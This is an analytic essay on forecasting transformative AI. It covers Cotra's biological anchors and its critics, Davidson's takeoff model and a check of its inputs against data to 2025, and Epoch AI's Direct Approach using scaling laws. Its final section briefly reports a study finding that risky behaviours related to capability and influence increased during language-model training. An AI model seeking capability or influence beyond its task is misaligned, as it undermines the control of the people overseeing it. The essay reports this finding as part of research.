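Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on long tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. To estimate when such training would become affordable, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes.

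- **Hardware.** The price of compute halves every 2.5 years or so, and the improvement levels off after six orders of magnitude. At that pace the limit comes into play only around 2070.
- **Spending.** Cotra expected a rapid increase to about $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025. After that, spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which itself grows by 3% a year.
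- **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods halve the training requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that varies with the anchor.

A hand calculation comes close to Cotra's median. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a figure she considered optimistic. By 2047 the price has halved almost eleven times, so a dollar buys 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has reached its cap, which is $470 billion if US GDP grows from $21 trillion at 3% a year. That pays for about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP of physical compute. If better methods have halved the requirement every three years, this is worth 512 times as much compute with 2020 methods, or 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is just over the midpoint of the requirement. The calculation leaves out her limits on algorithmic progress, which push the date back a little.

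Cotra's full calculation repeats this for every year and every possible requirement. It gives a 10% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by about 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

These probabilities concern whether somebody can afford the compute. Cotra expected them to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could still delay a project, and to understate it for dates like 2075, by which time researchers would probably have found another route. On balance, she treated the result as a rough central estimate.

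### Measurements, single sources and judgement

The calculation has many inputs, and some are much better supported than others.

| Input | Cotra's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses and signal rates | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1–2 signals a second | Estimates from measurements, to within about a factor of ten |
| FLOP per parameter | 1–100 per input | Measured in existing networks |
| Size of the genome | 750 million bytes | Measured |
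| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years | Measured trend; the limit is judgement |
| Algorithmic progress | Halves the requirement every 2–3.5 years | Mainly one paper on image recognition, adjusted by judgement |
| Penalty for human design | Ten times the brain's rate | One brief, informal comparison, plus judgement |
| Number of animals in evolution | 10²¹ alive at a time | One blog post, plus judgement |
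| Data needed per parameter | Exponent of 0.8 | Theory and past training runs, far outside their range |
| Spending | Up to 1% of GDP | Judgement, with the Manhattan Project and similar efforts as precedents |
| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | Judgement |
| Weights of the anchors | 5% to 30% | Judgement |

The single paper on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that programmers had cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition 44-fold since 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because nobody had a transformative model to practise on, so improvements in image recognition might not carry over. She acknowledged that others could reasonably choose differently. A halving every 16 months instead of every three years would multiply effective compute in 2047 by more than 2,000.

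Errors in most of the inputs based on measurement have little effect on the forecast date. A tenfold error in the synapse estimate moves it by a few years. Horizon length and the weights, for which Cotra had no data, can move it by decades. Karnofsky considered Cotra's method the best available for forecasting transformative AI, but trusted it less than models of COVID-19, which are simpler and more direct, or climate models, which large numbers of experts have worked on for decades.

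### Yudkowsky's objection and the bounding defence

Yudkowsky wrote the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mainly as an attack on Cotra's report. His central objection is that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky argued that matching a brain's compute is no more informative than matching its power consumption, because the amount one design uses is weak evidence of the amount another needs.

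Karnofsky replied directly to the dialogue, drawing on his earlier Cold Takes post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the report. But in his view, Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network on an astronomical amount of data, without claiming that they would build it that way. If that brute-force method works, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one by the time it is affordable, so the estimated date is a soft upper bound. Similarly, a person who knows how long it takes to walk from Leeds to York knows roughly the latest time a traveller will arrive, without knowing anything about trains.

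This partly answers the comparison with wattage. An upper bound needs only one procedure that works, and training is a procedure that turns compute into ability. Nobody has a procedure that turns watts into intelligence, so the brain's 20 watts give no such bound.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky really disagreed about whether a design like GPT-3's would work at the necessary scale. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that if developers scaled GPT-3's design up to the size of a brain, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he would expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky expected something not far from that design to be a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation.

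Events so far support Karnofsky's view. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that scaling would work and that an AI boom would follow. He judges that most of the challenges to her assumptions were wrong. But the bound holds only if the method can produce a transformative model, and nobody has yet trained one that observers agree is transformative.

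The bounding defence also changes the forecast. If Cotra's dates are upper bounds, then "50% by 2052" means "at least 50% by 2052", and only a late arrival of transformative AI would count against the forecast; an arrival in 2030 would not. That is a weaker claim than the one most readers took away, and it gives little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or for 2045. It also differs from Cotra's own reading. She too argued that there might be routes that need less compute, but she still called the result a central estimate because she saw errors in both directions.

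In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere objects to treating Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP as a safe maximum, which some readers do because they assume that repeating all of evolution would be enough. Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems, but natural selection also needed a world with terrain, weather, predators and prey. Anybody repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate that world in enough detail, which could take far more computing resources than storing text or running an old video game. The objection is a good one, and it means that the evolution anchor is not a true maximum.

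It doesn't weaken the forecast much, however. Cotra had assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being too low, and assumed that in this case no transformative model would arrive this century. She also had reasons to think that developers could do much better than evolution. She estimated that DeepMind trained AlphaStar with less computation than the nervous systems of early animals performed in one second, and AlphaStar is plainly more capable than a primitive jellyfish. Natural populations are also far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

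### The charge that it is always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also found Cotra's date of 2050 suspicious. The writer Charles Platt once remarked, half in jest, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years ahead, and Cotra was writing in 2020. To Yudkowsky, this suggested that a model with so many adjustable inputs had reproduced its author's intuition.

Karnofsky answered that Platt's rule fits past forecasts only loosely. He had read the same report and put his own median about forty years ahead, and he knew other readers whose medians were fifteen years or less. He also said that if transformative AI arrives around the middle of the century or earlier, "a few decades" was a good answer for most of the time people had been giving it. He praised Moravec for predicting AI in 2010–2020, repeating Yudkowsky's mistake of treating Moravec's date for hardware as his date for intelligent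 machines.

The reply addresses Platt's rule but not the adjustable inputs. If careful readers can use one model to get anything from fifteen to forty years, the model does little to settle the question. Marius Hobbhahn showed this more directly in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He kept Cotra's structure, put in values he found more plausible, and got a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 75% by 2052. Inputs from tournament forecasters, put into the same model, gave later dates than Cotra's.

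### Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist made the narrower argument that the conclusion depends on Moore's law, the decades-old trend of ever cheaper computing, and that the biology distracts from this. In his view, almost any requirement comes within reach if computing keeps getting cheaper for another half-century, and the anchors hardly matter if it doesn't.

In his 2022 review of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is one background condition among many and that Cotra states it openly. Every forecast leaves out many things that could upset it, and a reader who expects hardware progress to stall can change that input.

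The hand calculation above gives some idea of who is right. Effective compute increases by nearly twelve orders of magnitude from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to the 2047 level. Growth in spending accounts for almost half of this increase, cheaper hardware for 3.3 orders and better algorithms for 2.7. Spending therefore contributes more overall than Moore's law, but it cannot keep doubling once it reaches 1% of GDP, and from then on cheaper hardware is the largest source of growth. If the price of compute stopped falling in 2030, the calculation would reach the requirement in about 2064 instead of 2047.

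Nostalgebraist is therefore right that the date is sensitive to this assumption, though Cotra did not hide it, as Alexander points out. Much of the report is a conditional projection, which Cotra acknowledged when she described the model as assuming "business-as-usual" trends in algorithms, spending and prices.

### Does so wide a distribution tell anyone anything?

A commenter on Cotra's draft raised a more basic doubt, as did Jennifer Lin in a longer review in 2022. A sensible person would have been very uncertain about the training requirement before reading the report, and would come away from it with a distribution over 20 orders of magnitude. If the anchors leave the reader about as uncertain as before, it's not clear what the biology has contributed.

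A rough way to test this is to ignore the anchors in the middle. Suppose someone keeps Cotra's 10% for "none of these" and spreads the other 90% evenly, in orders of magnitude, between AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and evolution's 10⁴¹. The median of that distribution is 10³³ FLOP. With the same trends in price, spending and algorithms, that much compute becomes affordable in about 2041, only six years before the date for Cotra's median. The objection is therefore largely correct about the median. The two endpoints and the growth rates mostly determine its date, and the long argument about horizon lengths changes it by less than a decade.

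The two forecasts differ for the early years. On the same trends, a developer could afford about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in 2030. The even spread gives a 30% chance that this would be enough, while Cotra's figure was about 8%. Hers is lower because she had concluded that routes needing very little compute were unlikely. She based that conclusion on the low weight she gave the lifetime anchor and on the argument that companies would already have taken such a route if one existed. Both are judgements, though she argued for them in detail.

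### Revisions

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a model able to automate AI research would be enough to bring it about, and that such a model could be easier to train.

By 2026 Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most of the discussion had moved to the late 2020s through the 2040s. People who still expect later dates mostly think the current approach to AI will fail. No transformative model has arrived yet, so Alexander's verdict rests on changed expectations. A later check of Cotra's growth rates against actual data helps explain why those expectations changed.

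## Davidson's 2023 model and the check against data to 2025

Cotra's calculation assumes that people do all AI research, even after AI systems become good enough to help. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) kept Cotra's estimates of the training requirement but added the effect of AI systems helping with research. Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, got a median date of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's method. His forecast is one of the few of this kind whose inputs have since been compared with data.

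### AI that helps to build AI

Davidson's target is AI that could readily do almost every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. His central estimate is that training such an AI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ FLOP.

His best guess was that AI able to do only 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would require 10³² FLOP. He calls the difference between the two compute requirements the effective FLOP gap. These estimates put it at four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

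The evidence for the size of the gap is thin, as Davidson acknowledged. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap of one or two orders. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, which he extrapolated to 120 points for a brain ten times larger. But the gap is more than five orders if the hardest tasks require training on months of experience at a time and the easier ones only seconds. Davidson's estimate of four orders is a compromise between these figures.

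The gap matters because AI speeds up its own development while developers are crossing it. To estimate by how much, Davidson borrowed a model of automation from growth economics. Suppose AI takes over a share x of research tasks. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI at least keeps pace on its own tasks, research output rises by at least that factor. It can rise further, since developers can run many copies of an AI, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. With Davidson's guess at the strength of that bottleneck, the speed-up lies between

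1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of research tasks therefore makes research 1.25 to 2 times as productive, and automating half makes it 2 to 8 times as productive. These immediate gains shrink as further improvements get harder to find. In the full model, faster research improves chips and software, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks. Davidson also assumed that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of the economy's tasks, and that spending then grows much faster.

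With Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 5 years if AI contributes and about 12 if it doesn't. He then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn randomly from his ranges. The median time fell to 3 years, and full automation had a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2043 and 80% by 2070. Replacing Cotra's distribution with one whose median was about 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date to 2033, so his forecast still depends heavily on the training requirement.

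If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between the 20% and 100% requirements brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help. But a critic who went through the model's code found a related effect that doesn't make sense. Raising the requirement for 100% automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while holding the requirement for 20% at 10³², makes the wake-up come about two and a half years earlier, although nothing has made the easy tasks easier. This happens because the code sets the 5% requirement by dividing the 20% requirement by the gap raised to the power 2.5/7. Widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven therefore lowers the 5% requirement from a 27th of the 20% requirement to a 316th. The effect is a by-product of the curve Davidson chose, and he did not expect the true curve to have quite that shape.

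### Expected growth and actual growth

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's estimates, which used data that neither Davidson nor Cotra had when they wrote. In February 2026, Scott Alexander published an account on Astral Codex Ten of what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast, relying on Crox's work. By his figures, Davidson and Cotra had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

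| Yearly growth factor | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and the 3.6 appears in both columns by coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was good. She projected a budget of $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025, which would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at her projected prices. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a success for trend extrapolation, although errors in her price and budget projections could have cancelled out.

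Davidson followed Cotra's more cautious assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, although most measurements available to him showed it doubling every one to two years. He wrote that a faster rate would bring his dates forward by two to five years.

Crox's own summary gives a larger contrast, 2.5-fold annual growth against 12-fold. His 2.5 is the starting rate in the web version of Davidson's model, before investors wake up to AI's potential. At that stage, the share of the world economy spent on computing grows by 19% a year, the share of that computing used for training by 55%, and the economy by 3%, while better software adds about a quarter. Those multiply to about 2.4, and slowly improving chips supply the rest. His 12 comes from multiplying Epoch AI's direct estimate of physical growth, four- to fivefold, by three for better algorithms. Alexander instead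 multiplied separate figures for spending, prices and the length of training runs. In Crox's account, Epoch AI's growth rates for spending and price, 2.6 and 1.35, multiply to only 3.5, short of the measured 4.6.

To see how these rates affect the arrival date, suppose the gap in 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP. By the arrival formula, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years (about 2042) at the expected rate and in 11.7 years (about 2032) at the actual rate. Crox's figures give 2050 and 2031, respectively.

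Faster growth in effective compute up to 2025 accounts for a little over four years of that ten-year shift, and the other five or six come from assuming that the faster growth continues. If effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year until 2025 and its growth had then fallen back to 3.6-fold a year, the gap would close in about 2037.

Constant growth is a simplification. Cotra assumed that spending would grow more slowly after 2025, and Davidson assumed that progress would speed up as AI took over research. The actual growth rate would also be hard to sustain until 2032, because physical compute would have to grow about three-million-fold from GPT-3, to some 10³⁰ FLOP in a single run. Crox expected energy to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP and data at around 10³⁰, and he assumed that growth would slow in his central scenario.

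### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but this leaves out half of what Crox did. Crox changed both the growth rates and the training requirement, and reported the effect of each.

| Settings in the web version of the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
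| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The web version starts from 2040 because it uses a single set of best guesses, while 2043 is the median of the 10,000 runs. Crox's headline date of 2030 is a rounded average of a central scenario of 2027–2028, an aggressive one of 2026 and a conservative one of 2035.

The new training requirement is mostly a judgement, whereas the growth rates are at least estimated from data. Crox thought that companies could use the leading systems of late 2024 to automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and took 2.5% as his central figure. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, using the published details of Meta's Llama 3.1 and, for systems such as OpenAI's o1, guesses based on the prices that developers charged. On Davidson's curve, effective compute rises by six orders of magnitude between 1% automation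 and 100%. About 5.3 of those remain after 2.5%, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, a five-thousandth of Davidson's 10³⁶.

To support his figure, Crox cited a set of research-engineering problems on which late-2024 systems scored about as well as human experts given four hours. He also cited interviews in which AI researchers expected automation to come first through software engineering. Neither source gives a percentage, and Crox admitted that his figure was hard to ground in data. In his conservative scenario, with 1% automation and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the compute requirement rises to 10³⁵ FLOP.

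It still makes sense to start from present systems, because what AI can already do is better evidence of how far it has to go than Davidson's 10³⁶, which came from Cotra's comparisons with biology. But this adds a new input to the forecast, on top of the corrections to old ones, and it moves the date at least as far as those corrections do. Alexander's claim that better estimates of two parameters would have produced today's consensus is therefore too strong. Better growth rates alone would have produced a date in the mid-2030s, which was still much closer to expert opinion in 2026 than Cotra's 2050s.

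### How fast do training methods improve?

Cotra's main source, the OpenAI study of image recognition, implies a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She also had Paul Christiano's reading of a 2013 review of six other fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Without her adjustment towards slower progress, the date in the example above moves from 2042 to 2038, so the source's rate was also too low. Alexander's explanation is that the study used a simple image test, on which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while frontier language models still had plenty of room to improve. He cites later work in which the measured rate varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

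The threefold rate that replaced hers is also uncertain. It comes from an Epoch AI study of how much compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance. The researchers had few data points, had to combine different tests, and could not separate the effects of better methods from those of better training data.

More recent estimates are higher and disagree more. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that a few models drive the result, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute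 to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. Groups of models that exclude them still show a 16- to 26-fold fall each year. One participant in the discussion thought even those figures too high, but considered threefold a year too low because studies of a model's main training run miss the gains that developers make afterwards.

The table gives the effect on the date if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year throughout. One column starts from 2020 with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, and the other starts from the end of 2024 with Crox's gap of 5.3.

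| Algorithmic progress per year | 12 orders from 2020 | 5.3 orders from the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 2042 | 2035 |
| 1.3 | 2038 | 2033 |
| 3 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 6 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 50 | 2025 | 2027 |

At the 50-fold rate, effective compute would have passed 10³⁶ FLOP in 2025, and no human-level system appeared. So either progress was slower or 10³⁶ FLOP was too low a requirement on that scale. A forecaster can't just put a higher rate into the old model, because the rate and the requirement have to describe the same kind of progress. A fall in the compute needed to copy last year's abilities may be weak evidence about the compute needed for new ones.

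Starting from present systems narrows the range from seventeen years to eight. The amount of past algorithmic progress matters less with this approach, because the systems of 2024 already reflect it, but the result depends entirely on the 2.5% figure.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a related problem in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra used a penalty for human design to state the requirement in terms of 2020 methods. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

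Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this, and it does look serious. If nothing in the comparison requires 2020 as the base year, the choice is arbitrary, and its effect depends on how fast methods improve. Moving the base year by twenty years changes the requirement by a factor of about 190 at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, and by a factor of more than three billion at threefold a year. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes this weakness much worse.

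### Replies to Alexander

Alexander found the episode encouraging for forecasters, because progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute and one bad parameter had caused most of the error. He still faulted the forecast, since Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 consensus. He agreed with Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra had entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values. If she had used distributions, she would have seen how much her forecast depended on the halving times and given more weight to early dates.

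A critical reply went further and rejected the method. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is off by about a factor of two. With five such guesses, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. The approach fails when the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all, and averaging several anchors doesn't help if they all come from the same faulty reasoning. Alexander had defended the average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a miracle at one end and an alien landing at the other. The two may cancel, but a reader would stop trusting the figures in between.

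This criticism is fair for the training requirement but much less convincing for physical compute, where the product of Cotra's guesses was nearly right for 2025.

The same critic argued that Yudkowsky had been right to expect a new approach to disrupt the calculation. Around 2024, developers began to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replied. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each numbered GPT model than for the one before, but probably no more than ten times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than additional training compute. Alexander considers this a bend in the trend, too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant defended Cotra, arguing that long computation soon costs more than hiring a person.

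Davidson had allowed for this in 2023. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that trading training compute for longer thinking could bring full automation forward by about five years. A compute-based model can therefore account for the change, but only if it also counts the compute used to run AI systems after training.

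A commenter under Alexander's article suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's date in advance, and that with a better figure for algorithmic progress she might have adjusted some other input until the answer looked reasonable again. The commenter did not accuse her of dishonesty. Alexander answered that she had used almost the only study available and that her other inputs had turned out more or less right, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The revision is decent evidence that the model had room for an earlier date in 2020, but not that social pressure kept her from choosing one.

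## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: scaling laws in place of the brain

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI tried to estimate the training requirement without reference to the brain. They objected that Cotra's method has many free variables, gives a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, and cannot be backtested because it makes no predictions about AI below human level. Their proposed alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law. Developers train language models to imitate human text, and the law estimates how much compute a given quality of imitation takes. Barnett and Besiroglu argued that if an expert could not tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model would be at least as competent as the scientist.

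### The Chinchilla law

The scaling law came from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. (A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about three-quarters of a word.) The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14%.

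N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability of human writing that no model can remove. The constants A, B, α and β determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

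Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and for any compute budget, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss. A scaling law published in 2020 implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow about equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

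### From loss to a training requirement

Barnett and Besiroglu imagined a judge who reads a text token by token and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The more tokens the judge needs, the better the imitation. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and almost every game ends sooner, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

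An ideal judge knows the exact probability of every token under both hypotheses. Starting from even odds, this judge gains on average L − E units of evidence per token, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.2 units. One time in ten the judge ends up confident of the wrong answer, so the average net evidence at the end is 80% of that, or 1.76 units. People extract less from each token, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the number of tokens by a slowdown factor S:

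tokens a human judge needs = S × 1.76 ÷ (L − E)

Epoch AI used a median of 53 for S. With the published constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.247 above E. An ideal judge would therefore need 7 tokens and a human judge about 380, which is less than a page.

Epoch AI based its threshold for transformative AI on the length of the average scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. The excess loss must then fall to 53 × 1.76 ÷ 5,600 = 0.017. When compute is split optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term contributes 0.0075 and the data term 0.0091. These values imply 8 × 10¹³ parameters and 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Training compute (6ND) is then about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 35 million times Chinchilla's. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Alexander reported, effective compute would rise from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to this threshold in about six years.

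The result is extremely sensitive to the length of text. Because α and β are small, the compute required for training grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the length. Doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about three million. The relationship is linear only between the logarithms of length and compute, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear between the quantities themselves.

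The constants have changed too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. One of the original researchers confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding β to two digits made the fit even worse. DeepMind had also reported error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

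The table repeats the calculation with both sets of constants.

| Length of convincing text | Slowdown of the judge | Requirement, original constants (FLOP) | Requirement, corrected constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 250 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| One paper | 53 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| One paper | 5 | 10³⁸ | 10³⁵ |
| Ten papers | 53 | 7 × 10³⁷ | 7 × 10³⁴ |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is already more than the lowest figure in the table. If the corrected law holds, a judge 250 times slower than the ideal is therefore too lenient a standard.

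Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of either the slowdown or the length of text required, so they averaged guesses from Epoch AI's team. The middle 70% of the guesses runs from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length and from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown. If the two vary independently and the original constants hold, the middle 80% of the training requirement runs from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP, which is hardly an improvement on the range they had criticised in Cotra's report.

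The main advantage of the Direct Approach is that experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them for quick and well-calibrated answers, and comparing their speed with the ideal judge's. They also suggested estimating the compute needed for noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing the estimates with the compute developers used to master those games. No similar experiment could narrow the horizon lengths in Cotra's model.

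### The default forecast

Epoch AI combined the training requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, spending and hardware to estimate a date, and released the interactive model in May 2023. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the model's default settings gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. With tournament forecasters' lower growth rates, the median is 2052 or later.

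Epoch AI warned that these outputs were not its researchers' all-things-considered views. They illustrate what would happen if current trends continued. Besiroglu himself expected a later date. In April 2025, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a listing for a podcast interview with him and his colleague Ege Erdil, gave their timelines as 2045 or beyond.

The default date has also moved without any new evidence about the slowdown or the length of text. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its assumptions about growth in spending and algorithmic progress. By May 2024 the median was 2033, according to *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios. Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with an 85% chance by 2050.

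Convergence Analysis also varied the two guessed inputs. Requiring about ten papers' worth of convincing text moved the median date from 2033 to 2057, and assuming a judge only two to five times slower than the ideal moved it to 2076. When the group put the corrected constants into a separate version of Epoch AI's code, the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

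### Can developers predict loss?

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss. It fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made the prediction shortly after the main training run began. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate, but OpenAI published the prediction only after the run had finished.

Other developers have since made such predictions in public. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model for which the Marin team, which trains language models openly, announced a loss of 2.252 in advance. The finished model did better than that, either slightly or by a lot, and the team could not adjust its forecast afterwards. Marin Community's *About Delphi*, which describes another Marin model, cites a 2026 report that, according to its title, successfully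 extrapolated to 300 times the compute used in the fit.

These are good results by the standards of this field, but the worked example extrapolates much further, to 35 million times Chinchilla's compute, and Chinchilla was already larger than any model in the original fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to the smaller runs, its errors in predicting the larger ones grew with the gap in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve in their own results but left it out of the formula.

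Some conclusions from the law are more secure than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that researchers often omit details needed to check their results. Small errors in the exponents are tolerable when a developer is choosing the size of the next model, but not when a forecaster is extrapolating over seven or more orders of magnitude.

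### From loss to ability

If the scaling law did hold that far, a model at the one-paper threshold would have an excess loss of 0.017 per token, which adds up to 93 units of evidence over 5,600 tokens. An ideal judge who read the whole paper would put the odds against a human author at about 10⁴⁰ to 1. The difference from human writing could consist of thousands of harmless quirks in word choice, or a few quirks plus a mistake in the central argument. Loss is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though only the first paper would be good science.

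Chinchilla's success shows that lower loss often goes with better performance, but it is harder to predict how much performance will improve and on which tasks. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. As compute grew, performance across the academic subjects in MMLU became more even, while differences between regional dialects of English changed according to how many people speak them. Risky behaviours related to capability and influence increased during training, but adversarial ones did not. A single curve for average loss hides these different trends. The worked example also assumes about 200 billion times as much compute as the largest of these models used.

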